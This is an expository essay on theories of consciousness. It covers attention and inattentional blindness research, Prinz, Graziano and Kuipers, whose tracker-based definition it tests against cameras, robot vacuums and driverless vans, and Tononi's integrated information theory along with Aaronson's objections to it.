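Their evidence that attention and consciousness can have opposite effects is harder to explain away. After you look at a coloured shape for a while, you see an afterimage of it on a blank wall. The afterimage is weaker and fades sooner if you attended to the shape than if you were distracted. It is also weaker if the experimenters kept the shape invisible. So attending to the shape weakens the afterimage, while seeing it strengthens the afterimage. This would be very odd if attention and consciousness were the same process, but consciousness may still always need a little attention.

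### Missing the gorilla

Much of the evidence that awareness requires attention comes from inattentional blindness, in which people who concentrate on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In an early experiment, people watched overlapping videos and counted the passes of one basketball team. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 79 per cent missed a woman who walked across with an umbrella. A later, more famous version sometimes replaced her with a person in a gorilla costume, and 46 per cent missed the woman or the gorilla.

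Experimenters usually test for inattentional blindness by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), Nartker, Firestone and colleagues point out that someone with a vague impression might say no, either because they are unsure what they saw or because they worry that a yes would suggest they had neglected the counting task. The researchers tested this in five experiments with more than 25,000 people.

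In the first experiment, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared near the left or right edge of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked them to guess which side it had been on, and 63.6 per cent guessed correctly.

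The result would be the same if 27 per cent of the group had seen the line clearly enough to locate it and the rest had guessed at random, so it does not show that everyone saw something. To find out whether only people who were unsure did well, Nartker and colleagues repeated the experiment with thousands of people and asked how confident they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group, at a level equivalent to about 60 per cent correct.

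Another experiment measured how reluctant people are to say yes. They counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display, and for most of them an orange or green shape crossed it for five seconds. Of those who had this extra shape on their screen, 71 per cent said they had noticed something. So did about 7 per cent of those who had no extra shape. From the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*, one can calculate sensitivity, *d*′, and bias, *c*:

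*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) = 0.55 − (−1.45) = 2.0

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A positive *c* means people lean towards answering "no". People with the same sensitivity but without this leaning would have said yes 84 per cent of the time when there was a shape and 16 per cent when there was not. The proportion of "blind" people would then have been 16 per cent instead of 29.

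People who denied noticing the shape still did slightly better than chance on its colour and form, equivalent to about 52 and 55 per cent correct, but not on which side it had appeared. These small effects are statistically reliable because there were thousands of people, but most of those who denied noticing the shape could still have seen nothing.

Nartker and colleagues tentatively suggest that inattention makes awareness fainter without abolishing it. They accept that the correct guesses might reflect unconscious processing, as many think happens in blindsight. People may also have paid the line some attention. The study therefore weakens the standard argument that awareness requires attention, including the part of Cohen's case that relies on people saying they had not noticed a scene, but it does not establish that awareness can occur without attention. Cohen's finding that people classify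 scenes less well during a hard task does not depend on such reports.

### Prinz: attention at the middle level

The philosopher Jesse Prinz explains consciousness in terms of attention, holding that intermediate-level representations become conscious when we attend to them. He borrows the idea that vision has three levels from the linguist Ray Jackendoff. When you look at a friend from the side, the low level registers scattered edges and patches of colour. The intermediate level represents a whole face as it looks from where you are. The high level registers that it is your friend, in a way that would be the same from any angle. Only the intermediate level resembles what you experience, since you see neither scattered edges nor a face from no angle in particular.

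The hidden rectangles seem to be a counterexample, because the middle level represents things like a rectangle with a definite position and outline. Mole calls the experiment unwelcome news for Prinz's project, and *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* cites the same work as evidence that attention is not sufficient for consciousness.

Prinz can reply that nobody attended to the rectangles in his sense. In *The Conscious Brain* (2012), he defines attention as the process that makes information available to working memory, the short-term store in which you keep a phone number while you dial it. A hidden rectangle can affect how fast you respond without its shape becoming available to this store. This reply would protect the theory from most of the experiments on unseen things, since they measure attention by speed or accuracy. But selection would then matter only because it leads to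 working memory, which makes the theory much more like the view that consciousness is a kind of access.

A phone that takes portraits may still meet the criterion. Its software works out which pixels belong to each person, giving it an outline of them from one viewpoint. It selects one person and holds their outline in temporary memory, where other programs use it to blur the background and keep that person in focus. A simpler machine could do the same with dark shapes on white paper.

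Prinz can exclude the phone because he thinks that consciousness depends on how the brain carries out these functions as well as on the functions themselves. He identifies attention in the brain with neurons that fire together in a rhythm of roughly 40 cycles a second, and the phone has no neurons. But a few hundred neurons in a laboratory dish might one day represent a simple outline, fire in the right rhythm and pass the result to a small store made of other neurons, and hardly anyone would be confident that the dish was conscious. We would also want to know why neurons matter. In a 2003 paper Prinz argued that we may never find out whether a machine made of other materials could have experiences, because we cannot vary the material of our own brains and report on the result.

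### Graziano: a model of one's own attention

To control your arm, your brain uses a simplified model of the arm, which psychologists call the body schema. In the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain also has a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it control that attention. This model leaves out the neurons and the competition between signals, and represents attention as something like an invisible power inside you that takes hold of things and makes them vivid. According to the theory, when people say they have an inner experience of an apple, they are reporting what this model contains.

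According to attention schema theory, you can attend to something without being aware of it if your brain's model of its own attention fails to register that you are attending to it. Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, predict that attention should then still be possible but harder to control, just as you can move an anaesthetised arm, but clumsily.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether a model of attention, or attention schema, is useful by adding one to a small transformer. The network learned to sort pictures into categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and to predict its own final pattern of attention. The training gave 95 per cent of the weight to sorting and 5 per cent to prediction. A second network then had to judge whether a record of the first one's attention was genuine or scrambled. It was right 53 per cent of the time when neither network had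 an attention schema and 81 per cent of the time when both had one.

Most of the improvement came from giving a schema to the network whose attention was recorded. The judge scored 71 per cent when only that network had a schema, and 55 per cent when only the judge had one. Learning to predict its own attention seems to have made the network's attention more regular and therefore easier for others to predict. The schema made no significant difference to how well the networks sorted pictures. In a game in which two networks had to colour in a picture without overlapping, pairs with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, against 1.76 for pairs without. This supports Graziano's claim that a schema helps with cooperation, at least in these networks, but it doesn't show whether a schema has anything to do with experience.

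If a model of one's own attention were enough for consciousness, Farrell's networks would be conscious, and so would much simpler systems. A camera could store the number of the patch it is focusing on, predict where the patch will be in the next frame, and use the prediction to move its lens. Graziano has often heard the objection that one could write such a program in a few lines of code. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, he asks whether the resulting toy network would be conscious and answers, "Not according to AST" (his attention schema theory).

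Graziano imagines connecting a machine that models its own attention to a perfect speech engine, which puts whatever information the machine has into English. If the model contains only the place where attention is pointing, the machine will say "Over here! Over there!" and nothing about consciousness. If the model depicts attention as a moray eel darting about, the machine will claim that there is an eel. But a machine with no attention at all, and a rich model of itself as having a subtle, nonphysical inner essence, will claim to be conscious. So on Graziano's account, we believe we are conscious because our self-model describes us that way. Attention is part of the account because the model evolved to keep track of it.

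This answer excludes the camera, but it seems to include something simpler. We could store a few sentences about a vivid inner essence in a text file, label them as a description of the machine, and connect the file to the speech engine. Graziano would presumably say that the file is not a self-model, because the brain builds its model automatically and the rest of the brain relies on it. The monitor that records a camera's own states raised the same problem for higher-order theory. We would need to know how much the machine must do with the description to count as believing it.

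Graziano does not say that the machine with the rich self-model would have an inner essence, because he thinks that we don't have one either. In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), he compares our idea of consciousness to a photograph of a house that has been photocopied too many times. The house is real, but it is not three inches tall and blurred. Similarly, our talk of experience is based on something real, attention, which lacks the magical properties we ascribe to it. He therefore prefers to call consciousness a caricature rather than an illusion.

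Graziano's main argument is that we can talk about something only if our brains contain information about it. If neurons produced a nonphysical feeling, that feeling would have to affect your neurons for you to say that you have it, and nobody has found neurons that detect feelings. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experience is something over and above brain activity, but less of a problem for someone who thinks that a feeling *is* a certain kind of brain activity, because other neurons could respond to that activity in the ordinary way. Graziano's argument does not rule out this second view. So his theory may correctly explain why we say that we are conscious and still leave open which brain processes are felt.

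In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb describe step by step how to design a machine with subjective awareness, and encourage engineers to try. Others treat a model of attention only as a marker of consciousness. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues cite recent evidence that large language models can monitor and adjust their own attention to some extent, but do not claim that this is sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. They propose finding a variable inside a model that represents its attention, then changing it. If what the model prioritises and what it reports about itself both change in the predicted way, its reports are more than phrases picked up from human writing. The text file would fail this test, because its description of a vivid inner life would stay the same whatever the machine was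 doing.

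## Kuipers's definition by sensor stream and trackers

A definition of consciousness that requires only a stream of data, or only attention, does not exclude video cameras. A definition that requires both might, if it specifies how they must be connected. Kuipers tried to specify this in 2005 and revised his definition several times up to 2008. He wrote part of it as equations, which makes it easier to check whether a machine meets it.

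### A robot in six equations

Kuipers separates the agent, the program that makes a robot's decisions, from the world. The robot's body is part of the world, because the program can learn about the body only through sensors.

| | Equation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| World | (*ẋ*, *ẇ*) = *F*(*x*, *w*, *u*) | How the body *x* and its surroundings *w* change |
| World | *z* = *G*(*x*, *w*) | What the sensors deliver |
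| Agent | *m*ₖ = τₖ(*z*) | How tracker τₖ describes part of the sensor stream |
| Agent | *m* := Update(*m*, *z*) | How the program revises its records |
| Agent | *H*ᵢ := Select(*m*, *z*) | How the program chooses a control law |
| Agent | *u* = *H*ᵢ(*z*, *m*) | How the control law sets the motors |

The sense vector *z* lists every sensor reading at one moment, and the motor vector *u* lists the commands to the motors. A simple wheeled robot has two motors, while a person has hundreds or thousands of muscles to control. *F* stands for the physics of the world and *G* for the way the sensors work, and the program has no access to either. The internal state *m* contains everything the program has stored about itself and its surroundings.

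A control law is a rule for turning readings into commands, such as "stay half a metre from the wall". The robot follows one law until a condition ends it, such as reaching a corner, and then selects another.

Kuipers uses this loop to explain the first-person point of view. Only the agent receives the sensor stream from its own body, and normally only the agent sets the motor vector *u*. He mentions an operation in which the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated a patient's motor neurons. The patient's arm went up, and the patient said, "I didn't do that, you did." In Kuipers's terms, Penfield had set *u* directly, without the patient selecting a control law.

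A tracker keeps a symbol tied to a changing part of the sensor stream. Suppose a man walks across a camera's view at 4 pixels a frame, and a tracker labels him "person 3". At pixel 600 he disappears behind a pillar for half a second, which is 15 frames. The tracker keeps moving its estimate at the same speed and predicts that he will reappear at pixel 660. He actually reappears at 655, and the tracker corrects itself:

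new estimate = 660 + 0.8 × (655 − 660) = 656

The 0.8 is the weight the tracker gives to the new measurement relative to its own prediction. This is a simplified Kalman filter, one of the methods Kuipers has in mind. A full version calculates the weight from the uncertainties in the prediction and the measurement. Because the prediction was close, the tracker still labels the man "person 3" and keeps his history.

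A tracker can be started by something in the stream, such as a sudden movement, or by the program when it is looking for something. A tracker for a person can also have smaller trackers for the head, arms and legs. If another part of the program needs the colour of the person's coat, the tracker points to the pixels where the coat is now, so the program doesn't have to look up a stored fact. Kuipers thinks we are confident that we see everything in detail because we can fetch details like this on demand, which would explain why people can miss even large changes in a scene.

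In the model, the trackers that the agent attends to make up the "figure", while the others keep following things in the "ground". The agent can shift its attention from one tracker to another.

### Vividness and bits

A robot needs trackers because it receives far more data than it can reason about. Kuipers calculates the rate for a modest pair of colour cameras:

2 cameras × 640 × 480 pixels × 24 bits × 30 frames a second ≈ 442 million bits a second

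He calls this the "firehose of experience". The figure counts raw data, so we can't compare it directly with the eye's output, which is only about a megabyte a second after the eye has processed the image. Compression makes a similar difference to video. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) gives 49,766,400 bits for one raw frame of high-definition video. At 30 frames a second, that is about 1.5 billion bits a second, which compression can cut to about 8 million without most viewers noticing.

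Far less information than this reaches speech. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) estimates that someone speaking four words a second conveys about 190 bits a second. Something has to select what gets through, and Kuipers proposes that trackers do this.

Kuipers also claims that the vividness of an experience depends on its information content. While he looks at an apple, a tracker connects his concept of the apple to a huge flow of data. Months later, he remembers only fragments and cannot answer questions that he could have answered by looking at the apple. A reader of his paper has the least vivid experience of the three, because the reader gets only the word "apple", which takes a few dozen bits.

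The examples are plausible, but the claim depends on how we measure information. Kuipers measures it by the number of alternatives an experience was drawn from. A colour word chosen from 4,096 possible words carries 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. By that measure, a view of a blank wall carries as many bits as a view of a busy street, since the eyes could have received the same range of images in both cases. We could instead measure how far the data can be compressed. The wall would then carry little information, but television static would carry more than a sunset because it hardly compresses.

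Kuipers could answer that the brain discards most of the detail in static, so little of it reaches a tracker. If so, vividness depends on what the brain does with the data as well as how much arrives. Pain raises a similar problem, since a toothache can be more intense than the sight of a whole landscape. Kuipers himself says pain is insistent because its purpose is to draw attention to a threat.

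### The five clauses

In the 2008 version, the interaction between agent and world that makes up consciousness includes:

1. a high-volume sensor stream and a motor stream, coupled through the world and the robot's body;
2. a "non-trivial collection" of trackers that supply constantly updated symbols, and that either the stream or the program can activate;
3. a "non-trivial collection" of control laws from which the agent can select to act fairly reliably;
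4. a process that creates a plausible, coherent narrative to explain recent events;
5. a good enough match between the agent's symbolic picture of the world and the world itself for the agent to act effectively.

Kuipers added the narrative to his definition in *Sneaking Up On the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (2007). He wrote that his earlier definition "omits an important factor", because it covered processes that take part in thinking without ever becoming conscious. The narrative describes what is in focus, and the brain puts it together up to half a second after the events. For example, the flash and bang of an explosion reach the brain at different times, but we experience them as a single event.

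Kuipers means these conditions to be sufficient for consciousness. In the revised version of his 2005 paper, he asserts that a robot that meets them "genuinely *is* conscious" and does not merely behave as if it were. He argues that if a computational model explains all the known properties of human consciousness, we have no basis for denying consciousness to other systems with the same structure.

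The argument is reasonable, but Kuipers does not claim to have established its premise. He tests the model against eleven features of consciousness listed by Searle and says it specifically explains five of them. For the other six, including mood, unity and the sense of self, he says only that the model is compatible with several possible explanations. One of those explanations might require something the clauses leave out.

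### Two ways to exclude a thermostat

Kuipers said in 2005 that thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners are not conscious because they have a single fixed figure, no ground and no ability to shift their focus. This reason is useful because an engineer can check it by inspecting the machine. The 2008 paper repeats this reason and adds that these machines have no narrative and cannot store sensory snapshots or use them to retrieve memories.

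Elsewhere in the 2008 paper, Kuipers excludes thermostats and autofocus cameras for a different reason. They respond to what they detect, but their versions of the six equations are "too simple to have recognizable subjective experience". Nobody can check this in the same way without knowing how much complexity is enough. A current autofocus camera can follow one face, keep track of another in the background and switch between them, so the 2005 reason would no longer exclude it.

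The clauses use the word "non-trivial" rather than "too simple". Kuipers added it when he revised the original 2005 version, which required only "a collection of trackers". We can see how much depends on this word by applying the clauses to some machines.

### A fixed camera and one that follows people

A fixed high-definition camera has a high-volume sensor stream, producing 1.5 billion bits a second, more than three times as much raw data as Kuipers's pair of cameras. But it has no motors that affect what it records, so it fails the first clause. A plain camera also has no trackers or narrative. Kuipers's definition therefore excludes ordinary video cameras without relying on the word "non-trivial".

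If the clauses are also necessary, however, the definition may exclude dreamers, whose sensor and motor streams are barely coupled through the world. Kuipers might say that a dreamer still has the machinery for that coupling, but then he would have to explain why unused abilities matter, as with the replayed brain.

The camera could instead sit on a motorised mount in a yard and run software that follows several people. Its motors would change what it records next. The software would have a tracker for each person, which starts when someone moves or when the program searches for a red coat. It would also have a few control laws, such as ones for following one person, zooming out to include everybody, and returning to the gate.

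The camera also has the features that Kuipers's thermostat lacked. The person it is following is the figure and the others are the ground, and it shifts its focus when somebody else approaches the gate. It stores a picture of each person and uses it to retrieve their record if they come back.

The program can also produce a simple narrative. After the man reappears from behind the pillar, it can record that person 3 walked behind the pillar, stayed hidden for half a second and came out on the other side. It never detected him behind the pillar, so it constructs this explanation afterwards from incomplete evidence. Kuipers says constructing a coherent narrative is philosophically "no more problematical than a Kalman filter", which suggests he could not easily dismiss this one for being mechanical. The camera usually points at the right person, so its records match what happens in the yard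 well enough for its purposes.

Hardly anyone would believe that this camera is conscious. The only obvious reason to exclude it is that its three trackers and three control laws are a trivial collection.

Kuipers suggests that perhaps dozens or even hundreds of trackers are active at once, but he offers this as a description, not as a minimum for consciousness. A camera above a railway concourse might follow 60 people, and it could use the same program as the camera in the yard, running the same loop 60 times per frame instead of three. If the camera in the yard is not conscious, it is hard to see why tracking a crowd would make the concourse camera conscious.

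Perhaps "non-trivial" refers to variety. A system that tracks people, furniture, its own position and its progress towards a goal has to combine very different kinds of information. This is a better reading, and Kuipers says that trackers can follow a robot's place in a room or in a hierarchy of goals. A sketch of a theory can fairly use a vague word, but nobody has yet stated the condition that "non-trivial" stands for, and the definition needs that condition to exclude the camera.

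### A robot vacuum in 2026

Robot vacuums now have much more variety than the ones Kuipers had in mind. Roborock's Saros 20, announced in January 2026, navigates with 3D sensors and a colour camera (*Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review*, 2026). Roborock's *CES 2026* (2026) says the vacuum recognises up to 201 objects, and the company's product page, *Saros 20*, now says more than 300 types.

The vacuum maps the home and marks the positions of pets. If it approaches a pet, it stops its main brush and changes its path. It uses more suction for spilled coffee powder and only the mop for liquids. It tries different ways of crossing a raised threshold and stores the one that works best. If a person or a pet blocks part of the floor, it returns there later.

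So the vacuum now has a ground, and its figure can change. It can clean around a chair leg while its map still shows where the cat was, and then change course because of the cat. Its trackers and control laws are also more varied than the yard camera's. The narrative clause is harder to apply. A record that something blocked the space by the sofa is a very short narrative, though it does explain why that space is still dirty.

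Unreliable action seems a poor reason to deny that the vacuum is conscious. In the tests behind *Roborock S8 MaxV Ultra vs Saros 20*, its obstacle avoidance was unreliable on carpet. But people also trip over things on carpets, and a software update that fixed the problem would not make anyone think the vacuum had begun to have experiences.

### A self-driving car

Kuipers wrote in 2008 that nobody could yet build a robot with senses and reasoning rich enough "to be comparable with human consciousness", though he thought the remaining barriers were technical. Driverless taxis have since overcome some of them. Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* that in August 2026 Waymo opened its newest driverless vans to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

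Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars (which measure distance with laser light), 6 radars and a set of microphones for this system. The main camera chip has 17 megapixels, according to Waymo (2026). Suppose that all 13 cameras use it and send ten frames a second at 12 bits a pixel. The cameras alone would then produce

13 × 17,000,000 × 12 × 10 ≈ 26.5 billion bits a second

or 60 times as much as Kuipers's pair.

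Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what the software does with these data. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects. Another, which Waymo developed from Google's Gemini model, handles unusual situations. For example, it can prompt the car to turn round if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane is clear. A third part predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths, and a separate layer checks these paths before the car follows one.

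The car clearly has trackers, or something that does the same job. It generates paths instead of choosing from a fixed list of control laws, but it would be odd to count this greater flexibility against it. Its picture of the world is accurate enough to drive safely. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have.

It is less clear whether the car has a narrative. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a model that takes in the vehicle's history and produces "rationales" along with driving actions. A rationale such as "slowing down because the cyclist may turn" would explain an action by events, but it need not be part of a continuous account of the last half second that the rest of the system uses.

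| | Fixed camera | Camera that follows people | Saros 20 | Waymo van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled sensor and motor streams | No motors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trackers | None | A few, all for people | Varied | Many and varied |
| Control laws | None | A few | Varied | Generates its own paths |
| Narrative | None | A simple log | Very little | Perhaps |
| Good enough match with the world | No picture to compare | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

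If the rationales count as a narrative, Kuipers's definition seems to imply that the van is conscious. He can't easily avoid this by saying that the van's consciousness would not be comparable with ours, since he requires a humanlike body and knowledge only for *human-like* consciousness and allows that dolphins could be conscious.

The van is not a trivial system, so this result does not refute the definition the way the yard camera would. Some researchers might welcome it. Schwitzgebel mentions a 2017 article in which Dehaene and two colleagues argued that self-driving cars could be conscious with a few straightforward changes. But accepting that a car might be conscious is not evidence that Kuipers's clauses are the right ones. The van differs from the yard camera mainly in how much it does and how many kinds of thing it represents, and the definition gives no reason why either should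 matter.

### The comparison with life

Kuipers defends his appeal to complexity by comparing consciousness with life. Molecular biologists have explained much about genes and cells without finding a single answer to the question "What is life?" They found a vast range of more and less complex molecular behaviour, but no magical ingredient that separates living from non-living matter. He suggests that perhaps subjective experience "just *is*" the operation of a highly complex information-processing mechanism. This leaves room for the view that consciousness comes in degrees.

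The comparison is a good warning against assuming that a hard question must have a mysterious answer. But it gives little support to "too simple" as a reason for excluding a machine. A thermostat is not alive, and making it more complex would not make it alive. A modern computer chip has billions of parts and is not alive either. Biologists exclude the chip, as they exclude fire, because of its mechanism. If consciousness is similar, a large amount of processing may be irrelevant.

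Explaining consciousness also differs from explaining life. Biologists mostly had to explain what living things do, such as growing, healing and reproducing. Once they had explained how cells do these things, little seemed to remain. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the corresponding questions about the mind, such as how we select information and report it, the "easy problems" of consciousness. The "hard problem" is why any of this feels like anything. Explaining how a tracker follows an apple does not seem to answer it.

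Someone who agrees with Graziano could reply that the hard problem only seems to remain because our brains describe themselves inaccurately. That may be right, but it needs an argument about why we have this impression, and the history of biology doesn't provide one.

### What the definition leaves unexplained

Kuipers says that he has not solved the hard problem. He also kept it separate in a 2024 talk, where he presented trackers and the narrative as a proposal about the easy problem. His claim about vividness concerns differences between experiences. Even if more bits make an experience more vivid in people, a camera with more pixels has more vivid experiences only if it has experiences at all.

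In 2007 Kuipers offered a conjecture about why information might feel like something. He started from experiments in which people injected with adrenaline became physically aroused, but the emotion they felt depended on the situation. He suggested that arousal makes an emotion feel like something, while the situation determines what it feels like. Processing a lot of information also uses energy and gives off heat. A body with suitable sensors could detect this activity and interpret it according to what the information is about.

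A phone does something like this if it overheats while recording a video and lowers the picture quality, but few people would think it therefore feels the video. The people in the adrenaline experiments were already conscious when the injection changed how they felt, so the experiments cannot show what would make an unconscious system start to feel.

Kuipers could still be right that his structure is sufficient, even if nobody can explain why. People knew that willow bark relieves pain long before they knew how it works, but they could test it by giving it to some patients and not to others. We know of experience accompanying trackers, control laws and narratives only in ourselves, and perhaps in other animals. In those cases they occur alongside living cells, hormones and a densely connected brain, so we can't test whether the clauses of his definition are enough without these.

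## Integration as what the camera lacks

Kuipers excluded simple machines for doing too little, without explaining how much is enough. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi excludes cameras for a different reason. He thinks consciousness depends on how the parts of a thing affect one another. His integrated information theory measures this with a number, Φ ("phi"). According to the theory, the higher a thing's Φ, the more conscious it is.

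### The photodiode and the camera

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) asks you to imagine sitting in front of a blank screen that switches on and off, and saying "light" or "dark" each time. Next to you is a photodiode, a simple light-sensitive device, which beeps when the screen is on. You and the photodiode tell light from dark equally well, but presumably only you see anything.

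Tononi thinks one difference between you and the photodiode is the number of alternatives each can rule out. Like Kuipers, he measures information by counting alternatives, so one of *N* equally likely outcomes carries log₂*N* bits. The photodiode has two states, so its beep carries 1 bit. When you see the bright screen, you rule out darkness and also every frame of every film the screen might have shown, because each frame would have put you in a different state.

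The number of alternatives can't be the whole explanation, because a camera has many too. Tononi imagines a camera chip made of a million photodiodes, each either on or off. The chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states, so each picture carries a million bits. Yet Tononi assumes nobody would believe the camera is conscious.

According to Tononi, the photodiodes in the camera's chip do not affect each other. Each one responds only to its own spot of light, so the camera would take the same pictures if the chip were cut into a million pieces and every piece left in place. The chip is a single thing with a huge number of states only for the person who looks at the picture. William James made a similar point about twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence, and however hard they concentrate, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Tononi (2012) uses this passage in an imaginary dialogue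 in *What Is the Fundamental Nature of Consciousness?* and adds a million photodiodes that each register one dot of a picture.

If someone cut the camera's chip down the middle, a photograph of the Italian word SONO ("I am") would still come out whole. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the 200 million or so fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. Balduzzi and Tononi (2009), in *Qualia*, hold that the patient's consciousness then splits in two. One half would see SO and the other NO, and neither would see the whole word. Not all researchers accept this interpretation of split-brain patients, but the operation clearly changes what the brain can do, whereas the cut makes no difference to the chip.

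The comparison is a good reason to think that the chip as a whole has no experience, but a weaker reason to think that integration is enough for consciousness. A person differs from a camera chip in many other ways, any of which might also be necessary.

### Measuring integration

Balduzzi and Tononi show how to calculate the information in a small system. Their example is a photodiode with two units, a sensor and a detector. The detector is on if and only if the sensor was on a moment earlier. Suppose that both are on now. If we didn't know this, we would give each of the system's four possible earlier states a probability of ¼. But because the detector is on, the sensor must have been on a moment ago.

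| Previous state of sensor and detector | Probability beforehand | Probability given the present state |
|---|---|---|
| Off, off | ¼ | 0 |
| Off, on | ¼ | 0 |
| On, off | ¼ | ½ |
| On, on | ¼ | ½ |

The effective information is the distance between the two columns of probabilities. If *q* is the probability beforehand and *p* the probability given the present state, then

effective information = Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit

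States with *p* = 0 add nothing to the sum. The light outside determines the sensor's present state, so that state doesn't help narrow down the past.

Integrated information, or Φ, is the information a system generates beyond what its parts generate by themselves. Two of these photodiodes side by side narrow 16 possible previous states down to 4, which is 2 bits. But each photodiode generates 1 bit by itself, so Φ is zero, as it would be for a million photodiodes side by side.

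*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) gives the example of two units that copy each other. Each unit takes on the state the other had a moment ago. If A is on now and B is off, then B must have been on and A off. This picks out one of four possible earlier states, which is 2 bits of information. If we treat each unit as a separate system and its input from the other as random noise, A's present state reveals nothing about A's own past, and the same goes for B. The parts generate no information by themselves, so Φ is the full 2 bits.

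A larger system can be divided in many ways. Tononi uses the division that loses the least information, with an adjustment for the size of the parts. Two richly connected networks joined by a single wire therefore have a low Φ as a whole, even if each network has a high Φ. In later versions of the theory, if several groups of parts overlap, only the group with the highest Φ is conscious. Otherwise your brain, your brain minus one neuron, and the pair of you and someone you are talking to might all count as separate subjects.

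The weakest link is very hard to find in practice, and nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain. There are 7 ways of dividing four units into two groups, but about 8 × 10³⁴ ways of dividing 117.

### Why a one-way classifier scores zero

In the sensor-and-detector photodiode, signals travel only from the sensor to the detector. It still has a Φ of 1 bit under the 2009 definition, because neither unit alone carries any information about the past. Accordingly, one of Tononi's characters in the 2012 dialogue says that a single photodiode has "a wisp of consciousness", while the camera has none.

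Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, changed the definition to require that every part of a conscious system both affect the rest of the system and depend on it. They compare the system to a company's board. An employee who types up a recording of the board's meeting depends on what the board did, but is not part of the board if he or she has no way of influencing it.

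To apply this requirement, Oizumi and colleagues cut the connections in one direction at a time and use whichever cut makes the least difference. The detector sends nothing back to the sensor, so cutting the connections in that direction makes no difference, and Φ is zero.

The four-pixel classifier also has a Φ of zero when built as a circuit. Nothing in the classifier affects the pixels, so they cannot belong to a conscious system. The scores for "vertical" and "horizontal" affect nothing else in it, so they cannot belong to one either. This leaves the four numbers in the middle, which do not affect each other. One can strip away the first and last layers of a much larger classifier in the same way, repeatedly, until nothing integrated remains. Φ is therefore zero for any system whose signals travel only forwards, even if it recognises faces well.

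Lamme also thinks that vision needs feedback to be conscious, but he bases this on brain experiments, while Oizumi and colleagues derive it from the claim that every experience is unified. They also require only that the feedback connections be able to carry signals, even if they aren't carrying any.

The unity of experience does not obviously lead to this particular formula. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the definition of Φ kept changing if the theory's basic principles determine it. For example, the sensor and detector had 1 bit of integrated information under the 2009 definition and none under the 2014 definition, although there were no new findings about photodiodes.

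### A photodiode with a memory

If a system needs a loop to be conscious, a very small one is enough. Oizumi and colleagues describe a "minimally conscious" photodiode with two elements, a detector and a predictor. The detector can receive signals from two light inputs and from the predictor, and it turns on when it receives at least two signals at once. The predictor turns on just after the detector does and sends a signal back. The detector therefore needs both light inputs at first, but only one once the predictor is on.

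While exactly one light input is active, the detector and the predictor each copy what the other did a moment ago. Oizumi and colleagues calculate a Φ of 1, on a different scale from the earlier one, and conclude that the device is conscious.

They describe its experience roughly as "it is like this rather than not like this", and do not think it experiences light. A temperature detector with the same two elements would have the same experience, because only the relations between the elements matter.

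This device is simpler than almost any other machine used to test definitions of consciousness. A thermostat might also qualify if we count the room as part of its control loop, though it is unclear whether the thermostat and the room would count as suitable elements under the theory.

### Aaronson's grids

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson objects that integrated information theory would make some very simple systems far more conscious than people. He says he can accept slightly conscious thermostats.

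One of Aaronson's examples is a system that treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at several points. The list (3, 2) stands for 3 + 2*x*, which is 5 when *x* is 1 and 7 when *x* is 2, so the new list is (5, 7). (He keeps the numbers from growing by using only remainders after division by a fixed prime.) Every number in the new list depends on every number in the old one, so however you divide the system in two, each part depends heavily on the other.

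Engineers use this kind of calculation to protect the data on CDs and DVDs from errors. Aaronson shows that, with a small modification, the system's Φ is half the information it contains. If the list had about 10¹⁴ numbers, Φ would be higher than any plausible estimate for a human brain, even though the system only evaluates polynomials.

Tononi replied in a 2014 essay, which Aaronson quotes at length in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the result and added that an even simpler system, a flat square grid of XOR gates, would be conscious. Each gate gives 1 if an odd number of its neighbours gave 1 a moment ago, and 0 otherwise.

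Suppose a million gates form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, with each gate connected to its neighbors above, below, left and right. A straight cut through the middle crosses 1,000 connections, each of which can carry 1 bit in each direction. By Aaronson's simplified version of the measure, Φ is 2,000 bits. If the same gates form a single line, a cut through the middle crosses one connection, and Φ is 2 bits. The grid's Φ grows with the square root of the number of gates, so a big enough grid can exceed any given value.

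If every gate in the grid is at 0, none has a neighbour at 1, so they all stay at 0 for ever. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, points out that this grid can still have a Φ proportional to the square root of its size. This is because Φ depends on what the gates *would* do in other circumstances. Oizumi and colleagues accept a similar result for brains, predicting that a person could be conscious while all the relevant neurons were silent, provided they could still respond. People who doubt that unused abilities can affect experience, as in the case of the replayed brain, will find this hard to believe.

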